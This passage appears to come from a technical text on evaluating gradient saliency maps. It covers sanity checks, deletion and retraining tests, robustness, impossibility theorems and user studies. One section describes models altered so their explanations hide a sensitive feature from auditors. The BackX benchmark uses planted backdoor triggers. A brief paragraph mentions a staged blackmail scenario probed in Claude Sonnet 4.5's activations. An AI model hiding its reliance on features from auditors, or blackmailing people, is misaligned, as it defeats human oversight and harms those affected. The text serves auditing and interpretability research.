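For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result of the randomisation test depends on whether the scores keep their signs. After several stages of randomisation in Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Suppose that randomisation reverses the signs of both output weights in the small network. The margin at P changes from 1.5 to −1.5, and its gradient changes from (6, −5, −2) to (−6,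 5, 2). The network now gives the opposite answer, but the absolute map is still (6, 5, 2).

The bird remains visible partly because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially for digits on an empty background. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), that the multiplication makes maps similar whatever the weights are. They add that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

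Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform surface and different at an edge, so a map of the derivatives traces the edges even when the filter is random. This is why Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

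### Disputes over the randomisation test

A saliency map can stay the same when the network is randomized even if the method that produced it is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too.

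They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, some pictures contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to recognise the digit while another learned the added shape. In another, each input combined two ImageNet pictures, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave different maps for a random network. These sample maps refute the broader claim that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on the weights, but they don't show how often the method highlights the right object.

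Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test compares maps. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

(2·μA·μB + C1)/(μA² + μB² + C1) · (2·σAB + C2)/(σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σAB is the covariance of the two patches, and C1 and C2 are small constants. If both variances are 1 and C2 is 0.01, the second factor is 0.50 for a covariance of 0.5 and 0.005 for a covariance of zero. A method that produced new random noise each time, without using the network, would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble random noise, so noise may account for some of their success.

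They also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact, so the lower layers still compute the features they learned. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. In their VGG-16 examples, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were irrelevant both times.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential after a layer is randomised. Suppose the random layer computes a weighted sum of two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total is at least as large is at most about 3%. Networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged,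 preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. A faithful map should change little in such a case, and it would score worse on the test as a result.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods whose maps do respond. Several of them helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly in randomisation tests, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, their argument about SSIM is algebraic, so that interest does not affect its validity.

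In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in two ways. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the effect of noise in the maps. Gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the difference. For methods such as SmoothGrad, which already average over noisy copies, the smooth version also makes them harder to distinguish from the plain gradient.

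The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map has become:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the map's values. If half the pixels fall in each of two bins before randomisation and a quarter in each of four bins afterwards, the entropy doubles and the score is 1. In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best on every network and data set. A histogram ignores where the values are, so the score would not detect a map moving from the digit to the background if the mixture of bright and dark pixels stayed the same.

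The team compared the three versions of the test by checking whether each gave steady results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. The versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one of the new versions scored higher than the original in each of the 16 settings, though once by only 0.001. Every explanation method examined changed to some degree when the model's weights changed, so they all passed on a strict pass-or-fail reading.

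### Deleting and inserting pixels

A saliency map can highlight the wrong pixels, and a deletion test checks for this. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value, a few at a time, and runs the network after each step. If the map is right, the output for the class being explained should fall quickly. Some versions delete the lowest-scoring pixels instead, in which case the output should stay steady. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly.

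The test needs no access to the weights and examines the actual trained network, but it examines it on strange pictures. Take the small network at P and the second version of it that gives the same outputs on every natural input, where x2 is half of x1. Setting one value to zero gives these margins:

| Deleted value | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 | −3 | −1.3 |
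| x2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| x3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Deleting x2 raises the margin in one network and lowers it in the other, although the two networks behave identically on natural data. They agree again only when x3 is deleted, which is the only deletion that leaves a natural input. A deletion score is therefore accurate about the network, but it partly describes behaviour on inputs the network will never receive in use. The effects of deletions also overlap. In the original network, deleting x2 raises the margin by 2.5 and deleting x3 raises it by 3, but deleting both raises it by 4.5, not 5.5.

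Researchers reduce the problem by choosing a less disruptive replacement. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, which keep the colours but lose the texture. They acknowledge that the measurements depend on the replacement.

The choice of output matters too. Srinivas and Fleuret, who read each logit as the logarithm of an implicit density, apply the same reading to deletion. If deletion changes the image by v, then

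logit i at (x + v) − logit i at x = log( p(x + v | i) / p(x | i) )

A deletion test scored on logits therefore measures whether the altered picture is as typical of the class as the original was, according to the network's implicit density model. This can differ completely from whether the network still prefers the class. In the earlier example with 10·x3 added to both logits, deleting x3 at P lowers logit A from 24.5 to 4.5, which makes x3 look like overwhelming evidence for A, but the probability of A rises from 0.82 to 0.99. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring the test on probabilities or classification accuracy. The margin would also work, because the added term cancels.

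### One set of methods, two rankings

Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test and a randomisation test on the same methods, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the deletion test, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average scores, one after another, and recorded the probability. Guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomisation test, so someone choosing a method by its published score would choose differently depending on which result they read.

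The researchers trust the deletion result more because it concerns a network that someone might use, whereas a half-randomised network has no practical purpose. That is a fair criticism of the randomisation test, but a guided backpropagation map could score well on the deletion test without containing any information about this particular network. Guided backpropagation tends to redraw the edges of the image whatever the network has learned, and blurring mostly removes edges and texture, so a map of edges could direct the blur to the most damaging places. Running an edge detector through the same deletion test would show how much of the score edges alone can produce.

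### Infidelity and Random Logit

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their size. For an input x, a map φ and a random perturbation I, it is

average of (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The first term is the fall in output that the map predicts when I is subtracted, and the bracketed term is the actual fall. A high value means that the map poorly predicts the effect of changes of the chosen kind.

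The choice of perturbation can change which map gets the lower Infidelity. In the earlier example, the score for x3 at Q was 0 with the gradient and −0.62 with the softened pullback. If the only perturbation raises x3 by 0.2, the squared error is 0 for the gradient and 0.015 for the softened pullback. If it raises x3 by 1, the errors are 1.96 and 0.61, respectively. So a low Infidelity supports a map only for changes about as large as those in the test. Doubling every score in a map also changes its Infidelity, although the displayed picture stays the same.

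Random Logit correlates the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class and counts a low correlation as good, so, like SSIM, it favours static. It can also give correct contrastive maps a bad score. In a two-class network, the margin for A has the gradient (6, −5, −2) at P and the margin for B has (−6, 5, 2). The correlation is −1, because what favours one class counts against the other. Satkiewicz and colleagues report the absolute value of the average correlation, so this pair of exactly correct maps would get 1, the worst possible score.

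### Removing pixels and retraining

A network may do badly on an image with deleted pixels either because those pixels mattered or because it was not trained on images with holes. Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to separate these two causes. They delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the data set and train a new network on the altered images. If accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. They train each version five times to even out chance differences.

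Integrated Gradients did poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a retrained network lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels had been deleted, starting with those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, did no better, but Grad-CAM did well. An earlier comparison on the same data, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), also found Grad-CAM far ahead and noted that Integrated Gradients did poorly although it satisfies axioms such as completeness. That comparison needed 120 training runs (eight methods, five levels of deletion and three repetitions), and its researchers did not attempt it on ImageNet.

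Deleting the pixels that a map marks may not lower accuracy, even when the map is right, because other pixels may carry the same information. Suppose a network identifies a red car by a few scattered red pixels. A correct map marks exactly those pixels, but a new network trained without them can use the red pixels next to them. Grad-CAM marks a broad patch, so deleting the patch removes the neighbouring pixels too.

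The measurements support this suspicion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that smoothing one method's maps raised its score to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes a more general argument. Processing a finished map by a fixed rule, such as blurring, without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network's decision. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet such processing often raised the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to score better on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on photographs of birds, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining. A better ROAR score is therefore not sufficient evidence that a map contains more information about the network.

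The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label. If a map outlined every handwritten digit perfectly, deleting the marked pixels would leave a digit-shaped hole. The new network could then classify the image from the hole's shape, which would make the perfect map appear to have failed.

Retraining is also a problem when the goal is to explain one particular network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so its results reflect which features of the data set are useful more than which ones the original network used. If a hospital's classifier relied on a scanner's label in the corner of each X-ray, a correct map would mark the label. After the label was deleted, a retrained network could learn from the lungs and stay accurate, and ROAR would count this against the map. DiffROAR has the same limitation.

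### Planting a feature that must matter

The tests so far have no correct map to compare with. Researchers can get one by training a network so that they know what it relies on. Yang and colleagues list four requirements for such a test: it should leave the explained network unchanged, keep the inputs similar to the training data, provide the right answer, and use a measure that responds when the map changes. ROAR fails the first requirement because it changes the network, and deletion fails the second because it changes the inputs.

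The BackX benchmark trains a network to respond to an artificial trigger pattern in a picture. An attribution method then produces a map for a picture with the trigger, and the benchmark replaces the picture's pixels with those of the clean original, starting with those the map marks as most important. The more accurately the map locates the trigger, the fewer replacements it takes to remove the trigger and return the prediction to normal.

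We can play this game with the small network. Suppose Q is the clean input and the trigger raises x3 from 0.2 to 3.2, which changes the answer from A to B. Only x3 differs, so restoring it is the only repair. A method that ranks the evidence for B should put x3 first.

| Method | Evidence for B from x1 | from x2 | from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient of B − A | −6 | 5 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients of B − A, baseline zero | −6 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

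Integrated Gradients succeeds with its first choice and the gradient does not. But the benchmark tests for contribution, while the gradient measures sensitivity. A low score is therefore a reason not to use the gradient to measure contribution, but it doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong.

Yang and colleagues count their benchmark as satisfying three and a half of the four criteria, and existing benchmarks as satisfying between two and three. Theirs only half satisfies one criterion because a picture with part of the trigger restored is again unlike the training data. The planted cue is also much simpler than ordinary evidence, since it sits in known pixels and overrides everything else, whereas a network may recognise a dog by a mixture of fur, outline and background. A method that finds the trigger has therefore shown only that it can find a strong cue of this sort.

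Other sources of correct answers have defects too. Some benchmarks use human-drawn object outlines, but a network may rely on the background. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them, so its designers know which object determines the answer to each question. Yang and colleagues argue that a network may still use an object's shadow, which can fall outside the object's outline.

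Even small artificial tasks can give conflicting results. In Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the irrelevant pattern as well as the digit, whereas in Yona and Greenfeld's paired ImageNet pictures they highlighted only the picture that decided the label. Both tasks placed the relevant object at random, so the varying position alone cannot explain the difference. Yona and Greenfeld started from a pretrained network and based their finding on sample maps, while Shah and colleagues trained from scratch and traced the cause of the failure by fixing the digit's position. The BlockMNIST result is better supported, but neither result is enough to rank the methods in general.

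### Changing the map without changing the answer

If a network treats two nearly identical pictures in the same way, the explanations for them should also be similar. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, and Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), showed that they often are not. They found barely visible changes to photographs that drastically altered the saliency map but, unlike adversarial perturbations, left the prediction unchanged.

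The small network's gradient changes abruptly at the point where h2 switches on. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, raising x3 from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the margin only from 4.5 to 4.48, but the gradient jumps from (6, −3, 0) to (6, −5, −2). As a result, x3 appears on the saliency map, where it was absent before.

The general explanation is curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. Let g be the gradient of an output and H its matrix of second derivatives. For a smooth network and a small change δ,

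output changes by about g·δ, and gradient changes by about H·δ

To change the saliency map without changing the network's answer, a perturbation δ must make H·δ large while keeping g·δ near zero for every logit, where g is a logit's gradient and H is the Hessian of the logit being explained. For an image with 150,528 values and 1,000 classes, the second condition rules out at most 1,000 independent directions, leaving at least 149,528. If the network curves strongly along any of these, a small step in that direction changes the map. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear piece, but crossing many borders between pieces has a similar effect.

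Averaging along a path does not remove the dependence. For a single unit f(x) = H(w·x), where H is now the activation function, Bhusal and colleagues prove that moving the input from x to x′ changes the Integrated Gradients scores by at most

( s·|w| + ½·c·|w|²·|x − x₀| ) · |x′ − x|

where x₀ is the baseline, s the steepest slope of H and c its largest curvature. The bound for the plain gradient contains only the curvature, whereas this one adds a term for the slope and grows with the distance from the baseline.

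Dombrowski and colleagues address this by smoothing the activation functions. Softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, resembles ReLU but bends gradually, with a curvature of at most β/4. With β = 10 in both hidden units, the gradient is about (6, −3.95, −0.95) at x3 = 0.49 and about (6, −4.05, −1.05) at x3 = 0.51, so it no longer jumps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Softplus, together with a smooth substitute for max-pooling, also improved Infidelity.

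As with SmoothGrad, the steadier map explains a slightly different function. At x3 = 0.51, the original network gives B a logit of 0.02, and the smoothed one gives it about 0.15. Smoothing only a copy of the network leaves the classifier's weights and outputs unchanged, but the map then explains the copy. Stability is worth measuring only for maps that have passed the other tests, because a method that returned the same map for every input would also be perfectly stable.

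### Models altered to give misleading maps

The person who supplies the network may want to hide what it relies on. Heo and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that a model can be altered so that its explanations mislead while its predictions stay accurate. The simplest alteration adds the same function to every logit, but taking the gradient of the margin exposes this, because the added function cancels. Anders and colleagues, in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), instead changed the model's behavior away from the data manifold, which the training data do not constrain. Using the margin does not prevent this.

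In the small network, adding 12·(x2 − x1/2) to the margin changes nothing on natural inputs, where x2 = x1/2. But it changes the gradient at P from (6, −5, −2) to (0, 7, −2), so x1 disappears from the saliency map. If x1 were an applicant's sex or ethnic background, an auditor looking at the map would find no sign of it.

A deletion test would not expose the alteration. Setting x2 to zero at P now lowers the margin from 1.5 to −2, and setting x1 to zero raises it to 3. This appears to confirm that x2 is the main evidence for A and that x1 is not evidence for it. The test is misleading in the same way as the map because deletion relies on the same unnatural inputs that the alteration exploits. Randomising the weights would not expose the alteration either, because the gradient depends on them.

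Anders and colleagues propose projecting the explanation onto the data manifold. Here the projection gives (2.8, 1.4, −2), the same as before the alteration, and x1 is visible again. For photographs, an auditor has to estimate the manifold from data, and the estimate may leave some of the manipulation in place. The auditor can instead test the network directly by comparing its decisions on pairs of real cases that differ in the suspected feature and in whatever naturally varies with it. The altered network will treat such pairs as the original did, unless its supplier changed the decisions as well as the explanations.

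Pictures made by following a gradient have the same weakness. A feature visualisation is made by starting from noise and changing the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. People take the result to show what the unit detects. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations show patterns unrelated to what the units respond to in natural images. This is possible because the search produces images very unlike photographs, and a network can respond differently to the two. A reader can check a visualisation by collecting the photographs that activate the unit most strongly and seeing whether they contain the pattern.

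## What a person may conclude from a gradient explanation

Suppose a saliency map for an X-ray classifier highlights a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. A doctor might conclude that the classifier uses the tag, or that covering the tag would change the diagnosis. Both are claims about what the network would do with a different picture. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias in drawing such conclusions, because people tend to accept a map that highlights the object they would have used, even if the network relies on something else. Computing a second map with another method may not show whether the network uses the tag. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

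### Different models with the same score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what a user can infer from an attribution about how the model behaves near the input. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of functions, one for each input value, then each value's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

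The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

The user's question takes the form of a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the output rises when a certain input value rises, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the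 rule does worst. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher sum.

Four piecewise linear models, each with one input variable, show why. For each, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about inputs from 0.8 to 1.2.

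| Model near the input | Output at 0 | at 0.8 | at 1 | at 1.2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| falling | 0 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | −1 |
| rising, with a high baseline output | 5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | −3 | 1 |

With one input, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The rising, flat and falling models therefore all get a score of 2, and any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule rejects "rising" with probability h at a score of 2, its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h. The two rising models behave identically near the input, yet their scores have opposite signs. The general proof likewise adjusts the slope of a straight piece outside the neighbourhood to give the score any desired value, and linearity allows this for each input value separately.

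A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input value would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the input has no effect on the output. The plain gradient gives the correct direction in all four rows. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can fail to do so. How small the changes must be depends on the model. At Q in the small network, the zero derivative for x3 correctly indicates that increases of up to 0.3 leave the output unchanged, but it is misleading for larger increases.

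### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The theorem is about the worst model in a very large class, but training produces only some of those models. If training favoured nearly linear functions, for instance, the scores could be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the theorem does not rule this out.

Errors are common even in some very simple models. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, with baselines that average zero and have a mean square of 0.75. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 0.5. A complete method gives a score of 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 4. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

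They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test examples per data set, they moved one input value up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attribution predicted both which way the output moved and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that value. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing.

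These experiments weaken the objection, especially for tabular data. The image results are harder to apply in practice because they concern single pixels, and people usually use saliency maps to ask about whole regions.

### Running the model instead

Questions about a model's behaviour near an input have a more direct answer, which is to run the model on nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere in a range of length δ, and that the model's slope never exceeds L. If such a change occurs away from the ends of the range, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch about 2ε/L long. After n randomly chosen runs, the probability of having hit this stretch is at least

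1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs find the change with probability 0.92. There are no false alarms, because an output that does not depend on the value never changes.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input values that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90%. But those runs search through every combination of brightness values. Someone who only wants to know whether covering the watermark changes the answer needs two runs, one with the watermark visible and one with it covered. The result does depend on what covers it.

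### Useful advice can jump

People affected by a decision often want to know how to change it, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, define an attribution as recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that achieves the person's goal whenever there is such a change the person can make. They call it robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people receive nearly identical advice. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

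The conflict appears even with f(x) = x². Suppose a person needs to raise the output by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Moving right works only if x ≥ −0.25, and moving left works only if x ≤ 0.25. To point in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates neither direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, which is zero at x = 0.

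A counterfactual explanation shows a person how to change the model's decision, but it can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. If a model accepts every point on or outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the nearest accepted point for (0.01, 0) is (1, 0), while for (−0.01, 0) it is (−1, 0). Two people in almost the same position receive opposite advice, and both pieces of advice are correct, so an abrupt change in an explanation is not always a fault.

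In an example from Fokkema and colleagues, an automatic check accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. If the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero and the saliency map is blank, even though darkening the background would get the picture accepted. The researchers recommend putting recourse before robustness when the two conflict, and suggest showing a person several workable changes instead of one. The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, because every rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input. Only very simple classifiers guarantee that the set is convex.

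Recourse also depends on facts outside the model. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are not causal effects unless one adds assumptions about how the data arise. In the small network, lowering x1 alone by 0.25 brings P to a tie. If x2 stays at half of x1, as it does in natural inputs, x1 has to fall by 0.43. The network's formula cannot show whether x2 would also change if a real person changed x1.

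### Can people predict the model?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. The 1,150 online participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations. Each participant did this three times and saw only one type of explanation. Some received no maps, and a control group received maps that marked visually striking regions and did not depend on the classifier.

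The study used three tasks, each with a different classifier. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the image, because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the final session.

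| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The type of map accounted for 8.9% of the variation in participants' scores on huskies and wolves and 4.2% on leaves. The differences between maps were not statistically significant for foxes. The large gain from Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves is what one would hope for, because a coarse map is enough to show that the classifier is using the snow.

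Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Highlighting an ear does not help if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the viewer can't tell which property of the ear matters. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The correlation is suggestive, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

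Scores on a deletion test did not predict which maps helped people, so a good score is not evidence that a map is useful to them. The test may still have value, because a map can describe the network accurately but be too complicated for a person to learn from.

A counterfactual image could in principle supply the missing "what" by showing the ear change shape. But Colin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants tried to identify which features biased a model, and did no better with counterfactual or concept-based explanations than with no explanation. The model in that study was trained on artificial images, so the result may not hold for the latest diffusion-based counterfactual images.

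### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay participants a more practical task. Each participant saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that detects prominent objects and does not use the classifier. The images included ordinary photographs and adversarial ones, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard cases.

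| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| map from hiding parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| map from the object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM scored on average only 0.14 percentage points higher than people shown no explanation, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. People shown similar training images scored 3.5 points higher than those shown Grad-CAM, or roughly half a standard deviation. On dog breeds, both the similar images and the map made by hiding parts of the image significantly lowered accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues observe that people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the classifier's mistakes on adversarial dog pictures.

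Heatmaps look more useful on ordinary ImageNet photographs when the results are weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. A simple cut-off on the network's confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But the object detector's map also helped, so the heatmaps may have improved accuracy by drawing attention to the object rather than by showing how the classifier reached its label.

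The researchers left plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP out of the main study because, in a pilot, they found the maps from these methods too noisy to be useful. In a further test with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar training images also did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%, but the groups had only six and five people.

### Can people find a shortcut they do not expect?

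The hospital tag in the opening example is a shortcut, or spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

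When the classifier relied on a shortcut, unwarned participants who saw no explanation gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or a list of influential training images gave it a median of 3. The explanations made people more cautious, but a 3 is not a rejection. Warned participants who saw TCAV scores gave it a median of 2, and no other warned group had a median below 3. TCAV tests a concept that someone has already named, so this success depends on suspecting the right one beforehand.

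Measurements on the maps help explain these ratings. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that highlighted only a planted tag, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. For hand X-rays with a tag, the average score was 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For dog pictures, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not rely on it. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. All the attribution methods were also poor at revealing a shortcut based on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

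*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. A good score would still not show whether a person looking at the explanation would notice the shortcut.

### Shortcuts that an intervention confirmed

Adebayo and colleagues tested which networks used a shortcut by adding the shortcut's signal to images, rather than relying on maps. They chose images that lacked the signal and that the network had not assigned to the signal's class, then counted how many switched to that class once the signal was added. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. This test leaves the network unchanged and separates the two kinds of network clearly, which the gradient maps of tagged images did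 not do.

An explanation can still help by suggesting which signal to test. Grad-CAM maps for the classifier of doctors and nurses led the researchers to an imbalance in the training pictures. After they corrected it, a new network was more accurate, which confirmed the problem but didn't test the original network directly. They could have done that by changing only the hairstyle in each photograph and running the original network again.

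Experiments with the Jacobian lens tested the original model. In the staged blackmail scenario, researchers removed words such as "fake" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations without changing its weights. The resulting change in behaviour is therefore more direct, though not conclusive, evidence of what that model relied on.

The husky classifier is a weaker example of discovery because its makers built in the bias. It shows that ordinary people can learn a known shortcut from maps, at least when the shortcut occupies a visible part of the picture. Many real shortcuts are harder to locate. Adebayo and colleagues cite a classifier of hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a mark in any one place that a map could highlight.

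### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence a user needs depends on the claim. The table lists suitable explanations for some common claims and the further checks each claim requires.

| Claim | Explanation to start from | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The output is locally sensitive to this region." | gradient of the margin | small changes to the region move the margin by about the predicted amount |
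| "This region accounts for much of the score." | Integrated Gradients with a stated baseline | the scores add up to the correct total, and the region stays important with other reasonable baselines |
| "The model uses this feature." | saliency map or TCAV score | adding or removing the feature in many realistic images changes the output, while unrelated edits of similar size do not |
| "The model would decide otherwise if this changed." | counterfactual image | the answer changes when only this feature changes, and changes back when the feature is restored |
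| "This person could obtain another decision by changing this." | counterfactual limited to changes the person can make | the model gives the desired answer after one includes everything else that the change would affect in real life |
| "This explanation helps people judge the model." | the explanation as users will see it | users do better than people who see only the prediction and people who see an unrelated map |
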